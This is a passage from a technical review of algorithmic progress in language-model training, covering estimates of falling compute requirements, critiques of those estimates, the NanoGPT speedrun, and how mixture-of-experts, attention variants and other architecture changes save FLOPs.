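| Epoch AI (Ho) | Language models | Judgment | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

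Later reviews still rely on these numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study and gives a two- to sixfold fall a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a three- to sixtyfold fall. The difference matters for policy. Suppose a dangerous capability takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today and a government can monitor only runs above $10^{23}$. The compute needed would fall to that limit in a little over four years at threefold a year, two years at tenfold, and less than 14 months at sixtyfold.

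### Why the estimates could be wrong

The studies in the table agree that the compute needed for a fixed score falls "several times a year", but this is weaker evidence than the same agreement among fully independent studies would be. Ho led three of the studies, and Scher used Epoch AI's compute data.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic problem with the time-term formula, which assumes that all models of the same date use equally good methods. Developers with better methods may choose to use more compute and data, or less, and the formula then attributes the effect of their methods to the amount of compute and data.

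The direction of the error depends on whether the best-run companies train on more data or less. If they train on more, the formula overstates the effect of data because it includes the effect of their skill, and the estimated rate of progress comes out too low. If they train on less, the estimated rate comes out too high. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and skill was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warned that the exact size of the error depends on how much skill varies, which he had to assume.

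It isn't clear whether the estimates are too low or too high. Large AI companies have both better methods and more compute than university groups, which would make the estimates too low. But DeepSeek has matched some competitors with far less compute, and a dataset full of companies like it would make the estimates too high.

Whitfill found one hint that the estimates are too high. The exponent $\beta$, which measures how much adding data helps, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Suppose better methods shrink the data penalty by about 4% in a year. To get the same improvement from data alone, a developer would need 2.7 times as much data if the exponent is 0.04, but only 11% more if it is 0.37. By Whitfill's rough estimate, the yearly rate could be overstated by a factor of nine. If that applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed to reach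 a fixed loss would halve only about every six years.

I doubt the error is that large, though Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The experiments used a formula with the loss floor $E$, and Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has none. Without a floor, the exponent is fitted to the whole loss, most of which no amount of data can remove, so it comes out smaller. The yearly term shrinks for the same reason, so the ratio between them changes much less. Ho and colleagues found that including the floor made little difference to the halving time. They attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill himself said the two studies could differ for many other reasons.

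Epoch AI's later method partly addresses this problem by estimating $k$ within one family. It compares models from the same developer with the same recipe, so differences in skill between developers can't distort the slope. However, the slope then depends on twelve models from a single company.

The least-compute method has a different weakness. If a company reaches a new score by using mediocre methods and an enormous amount of compute, the next company to match it will appear to have made a huge advance. This became the main point of dispute over Scher's figure. A critic argued that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3, and it reached the same five-point band with much less estimated compute, but training methods did not improve that much in a week. In a more extreme case given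 by Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Continuing at that pace for a year would cut compute by a factor of $5^{12}$, or more than 200 million.

In response, Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models weren't the main cause, but still thought the method was unreliable and the result too high. They ended up disagreeing less than the headline suggests. Both forecast the least compute that would be needed in September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model released a year earlier. Scher's central forecast was a twentyfold reduction, and the critic's was about thirteenfold.

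Errors in the compute estimates can also change the slope if they vary over time or affect one of the few models on the line. An error that affects every model equally only moves the whole line up or down. An early version of Scher's analysis estimated a fall of about 200-fold a year because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models. If analysts overestimate compute for recent models more than for older ones, the true fall is faster than they report. However, most of the data counts only pretraining compute, and companies now use more compute in later stages. Leaving that out understates the compute used for recent models, which makes the fall look faster than it was.

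Training aimed at benchmarks almost certainly inflates the faster estimates, because newer models are more likely to have had it. The Artificial Analysis index also includes tasks that require software tools, and hardly anyone was training models for those in early 2023, so an older model can look less efficient just because its developers had other goals. Later models also tend to reason at length before answering. Scher counts this as a genuine improvement in methods, but his critic objected that it replaces some training compute with inference compute. I think both are right, because these models do need less training compute to reach the same score, but they use more compute to answer.

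Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate mostly avoids these problems because it is based on how well models predict ordinary text. It is also the lowest of the main language model estimates, though it covers an earlier period and leaves out everything after pretraining.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, removes much of the guesswork. Contestants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible to a fixed loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips (METR, 2026). The starting point was a 124-million-parameter copy of the smallest GPT-2. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the improvements, also forbids changes to the training and test files. Every speedrun record comes with its code, so others can see exactly what changed.

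Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a record of 77.34 seconds, which brings the total speedup to about 35-fold.

Much of the 31-fold speedup came from applying the field's earlier progress to GPT-2 all at once, since the contestants started from an old recipe. METR found that techniques taken directly from existing papers or software accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for a further factor of 3, and ideas invented during the competition for only 1.6. New progress was therefore slower than the rate of about 6.5-fold a year that the full speedup would imply.

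*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) therefore spreads the improvement over the seven years since GPT-2's release in 2019, which gives about 1.6-fold a year in FLOPs. The choice of starting date changes the yearly rate fourfold, even though everyone agrees on the times.

The contest measures time, so some of its gains save no FLOPs. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* separates one group of improvements into machine learning and engineering:

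- Machine learning changes saved roughly 19 seconds. They included changing how far back the model looks during training, using different batch sizes and removing part of a layer.
- Engineering changes saved roughly 9 seconds. They included FlashAttention 3, a faster program for computing attention, and loading data while the chips were busy with other work.

The engineering gains are mostly wall-clock gains, meaning the chips do much the same arithmetic but spend less time idle. Both lists have exceptions. The machine learning list includes half a second saved by wider use of 16-bit numbers, which doesn't reduce the number of FLOPs. The engineering list includes a faster routine for symmetric matrices, which may avoid some arithmetic. *Aster* (2026) describes a clearer wall-clock gain, in which an AI system cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mainly by improving how the program reads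 from memory.

Gundlach estimates that these gains contributed only a factor of about 1.1 over the whole competition, and that FLOP savings account for nearly all the rest. This is approximate because he had AI systems estimate the FLOPs from the published records. The factor of 1.1 also looks a little low next to the 9 seconds above. This may be because fixed delays, such as program startup, take a larger share of the time as runs get shorter, and cancel out some of the engineering gains.

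The 1.1 is small partly because the starting code was already well optimized in 2024. Wall-clock gains look much larger when measured from the original 2019 recipe. METR cites an estimate by Whitfill that training on the same hardware is now 707 times as fast, including gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention. Whitfill's estimate for FLOPs alone is similar to Gundlach's, at 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. That compounds to a factor of 27 to 41 over seven years, so the remaining factor of about 20 came from changes that saved time without saving FLOPs. Gundlach's own calculation, based on the cost of training the largest GPT-2, puts this remaining factor at only a little over two for 2019 to 2024. He warns that the prices and training details he used could be wrong by a factor of four.

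A contest scored in training steps would come closer to measuring FLOPs, because faster code wouldn't improve the score. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a version in which AI agents may improve only the optimizer. The model, the data and the amount of text per step are fixed, so each step takes nearly the same compute. The baseline reaches the target loss in 3,325 steps.

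The speedrun's 1.6-fold rate is lower than nearly all the observational estimates, but it also covers less, because contestants work at a tiny scale and can't choose better data. Gundlach estimates that counting better data, and better use of it, would raise the rate to about 2.2-fold, much closer to the 2.8-fold estimate of Ho and colleagues. (Andrej Karpathy's figure of a 2.5-fold yearly fall in the cost of training GPT-2, which Willison (2026) quotes, also includes cheaper hardware.) Some of the tricks that win speedruns probably don't work on larger models, so even 1.6-fold may be too high for those models. Others clearly do, such as Muon, an optimizer introduced in one of the earliest records. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it to train models thousands of times larger.

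## How a better architecture saves FLOPs

An architecture can save compute by doing less arithmetic for each token, as mixture-of-experts models mainly do, or by reaching a lower loss with the same arithmetic, which is the advantage Transformers have over LSTMs. Many other changes save memory or time but leave the number of FLOPs about the same. These can matter just as much to a company's costs, but they don't lower the loss a model reaches with a given number of FLOPs.

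### From LSTMs to Transformers

An LSTM keeps its memory in a fixed-size set of numbers, called its state, which it updates with each new token. Because the state doesn't grow as the text gets longer, the network has to lose some old information to make room for new.

A Transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token. Each of its layers turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query $q_t$ with the keys $k_j$ of all the tokens so far. It then averages their values $v_j$, with more weight on the tokens whose keys match best:

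$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad w_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. This operation is attention. A layer usually performs it many times side by side, in separate "heads" with different queries. The result then goes through a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own and usually holds most of the layer's parameters.

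A Transformer saves compute over an LSTM only because it reaches a lower loss with the same FLOPs, so a smaller Transformer, or one trained on less text, can match a larger LSTM. At the same size, the Transformer does at least as much arithmetic per token, because each parameter in either model is used in about one multiplication and one addition, and the Transformer also compares tokens.

A Transformer reaches a lower loss than an LSTM partly because it can use a detail from thousands of tokens ago without having carried it through a fixed-size state. It also learns long-range connections more easily. When a word depends on another word 1,000 tokens earlier, an LSTM's training signal has to travel back through every state in between, and it usually shrinks at each step. If it kept 99% of its size each time, about 0.004% would remain after 1,000 steps. Attention connects the two words directly.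 In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that the fading signal would hold LSTMs back even if developers had unlimited chips.

Transformers also train much faster than LSTMs on the same chips, which is a separate advantage from needing fewer FLOPs. An LSTM can't process token 500 until it has finished token 499. During training the whole text is already available, so a Transformer layer can process all the tokens at once and keep thousands of chips busy. This shortens the run without removing any FLOPs. The advantage of Transformers is therefore larger in chip-hours than in FLOPs, and a comparison based on training time or cost would overstate the savings in FLOPs. The speedup doesn't extend to generating an answer, because a Transformer also has to produce those tokens one at a time.

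### Mixture of experts

In a dense Transformer, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture of experts replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The model can then store more information in its parameters without using all of them for each token.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, works this way in 58 of its 61 layers. Each of these layers has 256 experts to choose from, plus a shared expert that processes every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a layer handles a token, represented by a list of numbers $u$, in four steps:

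1. The router compares $u$ with a learned list of numbers for each of the 256 experts, which gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. These eight experts and the shared expert process $u$.
4. The layer adds up the results, weighting the eight selected experts by their scores.

In symbols, with $F$ for an expert and weights $g_i$ that add up to 1, the output is

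$$h = u + F_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top 8}} g_i\, F_i(u).$$

A router can end up sending too many tokens to a few experts, so that the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek adds a small correction to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, it lowers the correction for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. In tests on models with a billion parameters, this gave a loss of 2.253, compared with 2.258 for an older method that penalizes uneven use within each text. On the scaling curve of Kaplan and colleagues, the older method would need about 5% more compute to reach the same loss.

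*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 11.3 billion parameters in the experts of each such layer and 187 million in its attention. One expert has 44 million, so the nine that process a token have about 396 million, or 3.5% of the layer's expert parameters. The whole model, including the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token.

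DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rules of thumb, $6ND$ for training and $2N$ for each generated token, give the following comparison with a dense model of the same total size:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Dense model, same total size |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active per token | $3.7 \times 10^{10}$ | $6.71 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Training tokens | $1.48 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.48 \times 10^{13}$ |
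| Training compute (FLOP) | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Inference compute per token (FLOP) | $7.4 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ |

The dense model would take 18 times as much compute, but it would almost certainly also be better, because it would apply all 671 billion parameters to every token. The mixture of experts is therefore not necessarily 18 times as efficient. The right comparison is with a smaller dense model that only just matches DeepSeek-V3.

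*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen et al., 2025), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, made this comparison on a smaller scale. The team trained a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the mixture of experts averaged 45.5 across a large set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model. By the $6ND$ rule, the mixture of experts took $5.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to train and the dense model took $3.7 \times 10^{22}$, just over seven times as much. A dense model with 17.5 billion parameters would have taken about 20 times as much compute as the mixture of experts, but only part of that difference is an efficiency gain, because the 6.1-billion-parameter dense model performed almost as well as the mixture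 of experts.

This is unusually good evidence about architecture, because both models had the same training data and attention design. Before training this larger pair, Tian and colleagues had also used runs of at most $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to predict a more than sevenfold gain. The results varied widely between benchmarks, though. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the dense model scored 48.0 and the mixture of experts only 35.7, so the gain on that benchmark would be much smaller than sevenfold, and might be a loss.

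Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about twofold is much lower, though *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests perhaps threefold for a design as refined as DeepSeek-V3's. Tian and colleagues found that the design matters a great deal. They trained more than 300 models and got better results at equal compute whenever they activated a smaller share of the experts, down to 0.8%. In their fitted formula, however, cutting the active share from 20% to 10% helps considerably more than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The gain from activating a smaller share rose with training compute.

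DeepSeek-V3 activates 9 of its 257 experts in each layer, or 3.5%, almost the same share as the Ant Group model. A roughly sevenfold gain is therefore plausible for DeepSeek-V3 too, although nobody has published a matched dense model of that size. The closest comparison in DeepSeek's report is with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a dense model that took about 11 times as much training compute. After pretraining alone, DeepSeek-V3 scored 61.6 on the MATH benchmark and Llama scored 49.0, but Llama was slightly better at predicting text from the Pile, a public collection (0.542 bits per byte against 0.548, where lower is better). Some of the elevenfold difference comes from data, because the models were trained on different text and DeepSeek had raised the share of math and programming in its own.

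Mixtures of experts use extra memory to save arithmetic. The chips must store all 671 billion parameters, even though each token uses only 37 billion. They must also send each token to the chips that hold its selected experts, and DeepSeek limited each token to four groups of chips to reduce this traffic. Tian and colleagues counted only FLOPs, so the saving in time or money could be smaller than sevenfold.

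### Attention in long texts

A feed-forward network does the same amount of arithmetic for every token, but attention does more per token as the text gets longer. In DeepSeek-V3, one head needs about 640 FLOP to compare two tokens and use the result. With 128 heads in each of 61 layers, that comes to about 5 million FLOP for each pair of tokens.

DeepSeek trained the model mostly on stretches of 4,096 tokens, where a token has about 2,000 others before it on average. Comparing a token with all those before it takes about $10^{10}$ FLOP, on top of the $7.4 \times 10^{10}$ for the parameters. This raises the estimate of total training compute by about 14%, to $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. For the last token of a 128,000-token text, the comparisons take about $6.5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP, nearly nine times as much as everything else. A text of $n$ tokens contains about $n^2/2$ pairs of tokens, so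 doubling its length quadruples the arithmetic for attention.

Developers avoid most of this extra compute in training by adding long texts only near the end. DeepSeek extended DeepSeek-V3's context window from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 128,000 in two short phases. These phases covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, but took more than 4% of the chip time. The extra compute is harder to avoid when a model answers users' questions about long documents.

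Long texts also need memory. While generating an answer, a model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache so it doesn't have to recalculate them. It has to read the cache for every new token. If each head in DeepSeek-V3 had its own keys and values, the cache would take about 4 megabytes per token, or more than 500 gigabytes for a 128,000-token text.

The main remedies save different things:

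| Change to attention | FLOPs per token in a long text | Size of the KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| Heads share or compress keys and values | About the same | Much smaller |
| Each token uses only a selection of earlier tokens (sparse attention) | Fewer | About the same |
| Several neighboring tokens share one cache entry | Fewer | Smaller |
| A fixed-size memory replaces the cache (linear attention) | No growth with length | Fixed |

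#### Shared and compressed keys and values

In 2019, researchers proposed letting all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. This made the cache much smaller but gave worse results. Later designs recovered most of the lost quality. In one, small groups of heads share keys and values. DeepSeek's version instead stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. The layer can compute the keys and values for all 128 heads from 512 of them, and the other 64 record position. Storing every head's keys and values separately would take 32,768 numbers, about 57 times as many. With DeepSeek's method, the cache for a 128,000-token text takes up about 9 gigabytes.

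None of these designs reduces the number of comparisons, and working with compressed entries can even add some arithmetic. They help because modern chips calculate much faster than they read memory, so with a large cache the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. Millidge credits shared keys and values with taking practical text lengths from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. FlashAttention also saves time rather than FLOPs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the original version made some training setups about three times as fast.

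#### Sparse attention

Sparse attention saves FLOPs. In DeepSeek's design, a small form of attention called an indexer uses little compute to score all the earlier tokens, and the main attention uses only those with the highest scores. The model still has to keep the whole cache, since any token might be useful later. As Millidge points out, the indexer still compares every pair of tokens, so the quadratic term remains but is much smaller.

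*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines selection with merging. Its larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and mostly alternates between two kinds of layer. The first kind merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one, then selects 1,024 of the merged entries. The second kind merges the entries of every 128 tokens and uses all the results. Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens in full. In a text of a million tokens, the main attention therefore handles 1,152 entries in the first kind of layer and about 7,900 in the second, instead of a million. In each layer of the first kind, the indexer still has to score 250,000 merged entries.

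DeepSeek reports that, in a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOPs per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed. V3.2, a later version of DeepSeek-V3 with the same number of parameters, already used sparse attention, so the saving compared with ordinary attention would be much larger. However, DeepSeek counts an operation on low-precision numbers as only a fraction of an operation. V4's indexer uses 4-bit numbers, so a plain count of operations would probably show a smaller saving. In short texts there is no saving, because V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters instead of V3.2's 37 billion and so does about a third more arithmetic per token before attention.

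The smaller model, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters, but in DeepSeek's own tests it beat V3.2 on most benchmarks before any later training. It scored 68.3 against 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, though it did worse on the MATH benchmark (57.4 against 60.5). V4-Flash needs about 65% less compute per generated token. The saving in training was much smaller, because DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, its training compute was $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about a quarter less than DeepSeek-V3's. DeepSeek attributes the better results to architecture, data and training together, and the training changes included a new optimizer.

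DeepSeek's next model also saves compute when reading a prompt, which matters for AI agents because they often read far more text than they write. In an ordinary Transformer, every prompt token must pass through all the layers, because each layer needs its own keys and values for that token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 40 layers in which the upper 20 get most of their keys and values directly from the output of layer 20. Most prompt tokens can therefore skip the upper half. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each prompt token and 16 billion for each token it generates. For an agent that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 1,000, this cuts the arithmetic from $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, not counting attention. The design probably saves little or nothing in training, when the model has to predict every token and so needs all its layers.

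The same model stores its main cache in 4-bit numbers and shares entries across several layers. The cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as in V4-Flash. Going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context raises the arithmetic for each generated token by only a quarter, again counting each low-precision operation as less than a full operation.

DeepSeek says that before later training, V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. V4.1-Flash used less than half the training compute, about $4.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP compared with $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ for V4-Pro. But DeepSeek credits better training data as well as the architecture, so we can't tell from this comparison how much compute the architecture saved.

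#### Linear attention

Linear attention goes back to a fixed-size memory, like the state of an LSTM, so its cost per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. One recent version is Kimi Delta Attention, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed for its Kimi models. Its memory is a table of numbers $S$ that links keys to values. For each new token, the layer first lets old information fade and then corrects what the memory holds for the new key:

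$$\tilde{S}_t = D_t S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \tilde{S}_t + \beta_t\, k_t \left(v_t - \tilde{S}_t^{\top} k_t\right)^{\top}.$$

Here $D_t$ shrinks each row of the table by its own factor, and $\beta_t$ sets the size of the correction. The term $\tilde{S}_t^{\top} k_t$ is the value the memory currently gives for the key $k_t$. If it already equals the new value $v_t$, the memory doesn't change.

Unlike an LSTM, this kind of memory doesn't force chips to work through a training text in order. Millidge explains that researchers designed the updates so that chips can process different parts of the text at once and then combine the results. But the memory is still a fixed table that can't keep every detail of an ever longer text, so developers mix linear layers with ordinary ones.

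*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its one-trillion-parameter predecessor used full attention in every layer, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Because only about a quarter of K3's layers use full attention, its cache and the compute needed to compare tokens grow about a quarter as fast with the length of the text as they would if every layer used it, though total compute still grows quadratically.

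Moonshot AI says in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. This figure includes the effect of better data and training recipes as well as several changes to the architecture, such as a larger pool of 896 experts from which the router selects 16. The architecture alone therefore probably accounts for a gain of less than 2.5 times.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison between two kinds of linear attention. In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, the developers replaced Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention, a later version that uses one fading factor for each row instead of one for a whole head. The change lowered loss by about 0.02 and raised math scores by 2 to 6 points. If the loss started at about 2, it fell by 1%, which on the curve of Kaplan and colleagues is equivalent to using about 20% more compute. The test doesn't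 show how either version compares with full attention.

### Small changes

Most modern Transformers also differ from the original design in three smaller ways:

- Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network so that they don't become too large or too small. Newer models usually do this before each operation instead of after it, with a simpler formula called RMSNorm.
- The activation function is the simple curved function inside the feed-forward network, without which stacking several linear steps would be no better than using one. Many models now use SwiGLU, which multiplies two sets of intermediate results together.
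- Position encoding tells attention where each token is. Rotary encoding does this by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on their position, so that the match between two tokens reflects the distance between them.

All three take very little arithmetic, so they can save compute only by lowering the loss. Gundlach and colleagues found that these changes, together with a better tokenizer and learning schedule, cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5 in total. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* allows another factor of two for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, but this is a guess.

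A small change can also raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss. DeepSeek trained a model with 15.7 billion parameters using an extra module that predicted one token further ahead, then removed the module before testing. The model scored 26.8% on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 20.7% when trained without the module, but it was no better at predicting text from the Pile. The module changes what the model is trained to predict as well as its structure, so this isn't a purely architectural change.

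### Removing obstacles to scaling

Millidge argues that new architectures mostly remove the next obstacle that would stop a larger model from improving. In his view, scaling curves are smooth and predictable only after researchers have removed such obstacles, and looking for small reductions in loss at a fixed amount of compute misses the main purpose of architecture research.

Millidge's clearest example is normalizing queries and keys. Attention weights depend exponentially on how well queries and keys match, so the match scores can grow until a few weights dominate and the calculation breaks down. Normalization prevents this by rescaling the queries and keys. It hardly changes the loss of a small model, so it would look nearly worthless in a test at a small, fixed compute budget, but Millidge considers it vital for keeping large runs stable.

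He explains mixtures of experts in a similar way. The largest dense models have hundreds of billions of parameters, while the largest mixtures of experts have about 10 trillion, which would take far too much compute if every token went through all of them. Current chips also have plenty of storage relative to arithmetic, and plenty of arithmetic relative to memory bandwidth, so it usually makes sense for a design to use more storage in order to do less arithmetic and read less memory.

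Recent models also change how layers pass information to one another. In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which all later layers read. Millidge expects this single stream to become too narrow as models grow. DeepSeek-V4 has four parallel streams, which the layers mix with learned weights. DeepSeek found that unrestricted mixing often made training unstable in models with many layers, so it required the weights to be non-negative and each row and column of the weight matrix to add up to 1, which prevents mixing from amplifying the signal. Kimi K3 instead lets each layer draw directly on the outputs of earlier layers. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* calls this the model's only new component that isn't meant to improve efficiency, but it also lowers the loss. If it does so with little extra arithmetic, it is an efficiency gain in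 the usual sense.

If Millidge is right, small experiments underestimate the benefit of better architectures. But much of what they miss is that better architectures make larger training runs possible, as Patel and Han described. That would support the broad claim that architecture drives AI progress more strongly than it would support the narrower claim that architecture explains the fall in compute at a fixed score. It would still give the narrower claim some support, because Millidge thinks most obstacles start as small inefficiencies and get worse with scale, so removing one often slightly lowers a small model's loss too. His essay doesn't measure these effects. The Ant Group experiment shows that at least one architectural change can save a lot of compute well below the frontier.

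New architectures can also make training unstable. While training the V4 models, DeepSeek saw sudden jumps in loss, which it traced to extreme values in the expert layers. The router seemed to make these values worse. One remedy was to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the network, which made each training step take about 20% longer. DeepSeek turned this on only after a jump in loss and switched it off once training had settled, so it added little training time overall.

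## Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that better methods cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain this gain, but in small models they could account for a factor of less than 100. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from using a few old ones in larger training runs.

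### Adding up the known improvements

The first experiments were ablations, which remove one component at a time to see how much worse a system gets. The team took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped individual components for older ones. They trained each version at several learning rates on 20 tokens per parameter, then compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. A modern Transformer reaches that loss with only about $10^{15}$ FLOP.

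| Newer component | Older component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each operation | Normalization after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05× |

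The combined gain from these changes was smaller than the product of their separate gains. The team built a "retro" Transformer with the older normalization, position encoding, activation and learning-rate schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. For the longer step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

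Gundlach and colleagues explain this by analogy: a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Replacing one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each new part contributed. This is a problem for any estimate of progress that multiplies gains from separate experiments. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs, while individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9.

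Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so the team took estimates from other studies: about 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Even if all of these multiply, the total is

$$7.9 \times 2 \times 3 \times 1.6 \approx 76,$$

which is about 290 times too small to explain the 22,000.

### A steeper scaling curve

The next experiments measured how the gains change with compute. The team trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, using the same tokenizer and the same collection of web text. The final runs took three days on eight V100 chips. With the loss floor set at 1.9, the fitted curves were

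$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{Transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}.$$

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage depends on the target loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The advantage disappears at around $10^{13}$ FLOP, where the two curves meet, and below that the LSTM would be more efficient.

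The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one. So almost all of the change in slope came from the move to Transformers, and the later refinements shifted the curve without making it much steeper. Changing the optimizer from AdamW to SGD hardly affected the slope either.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a typical large training run in 2023. They split the total gain since 2012 into three parts:

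| Change | Gain at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they measured | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The first two changes together give a factor of 1,309, or 88% of the total on that scale, and the gains from both grow with compute.

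The second change was to divide extra compute between parameters and data using Hoffmann and colleagues' rule instead of Kaplan and colleagues' earlier one. With a budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the earlier rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the later rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

No experiment was needed to estimate this gain. Gundlach and colleagues put both recommendations into Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula and compared the results. Under the earlier rule, data grows only as $C^{0.27}$, so at large budgets the penalty for limited data shrinks as about $C^{-0.076}$. With the right balance, the reducible loss shrinks as $C^{-0.154}$. The gain from correcting the balance therefore grows as

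$$C^{\,0.154/0.076 \,-\, 1}$$

when $C$ is the compute used with the better balance, or as about $C^{0.51}$ when $C$ is the compute used with the worse one. The full formula gives almost no gain at $10^{19}$ FLOP, a factor of 1.2 at $10^{20}$, 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ and about 18 at $10^{24}$.

This correction doesn't involve a new architecture. It also mattered less in practice than in theory, because developers didn't follow the earlier rule exactly. For GPT-3's budget, the rule gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used about a third as many parameters and three times as many tokens.

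The total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 it is supposed to explain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their exponents could account for the difference. Including their estimates for data and tokenizers would bring the total to about 16,000 if the gains multiplied fully, but the ablations suggest they might not.

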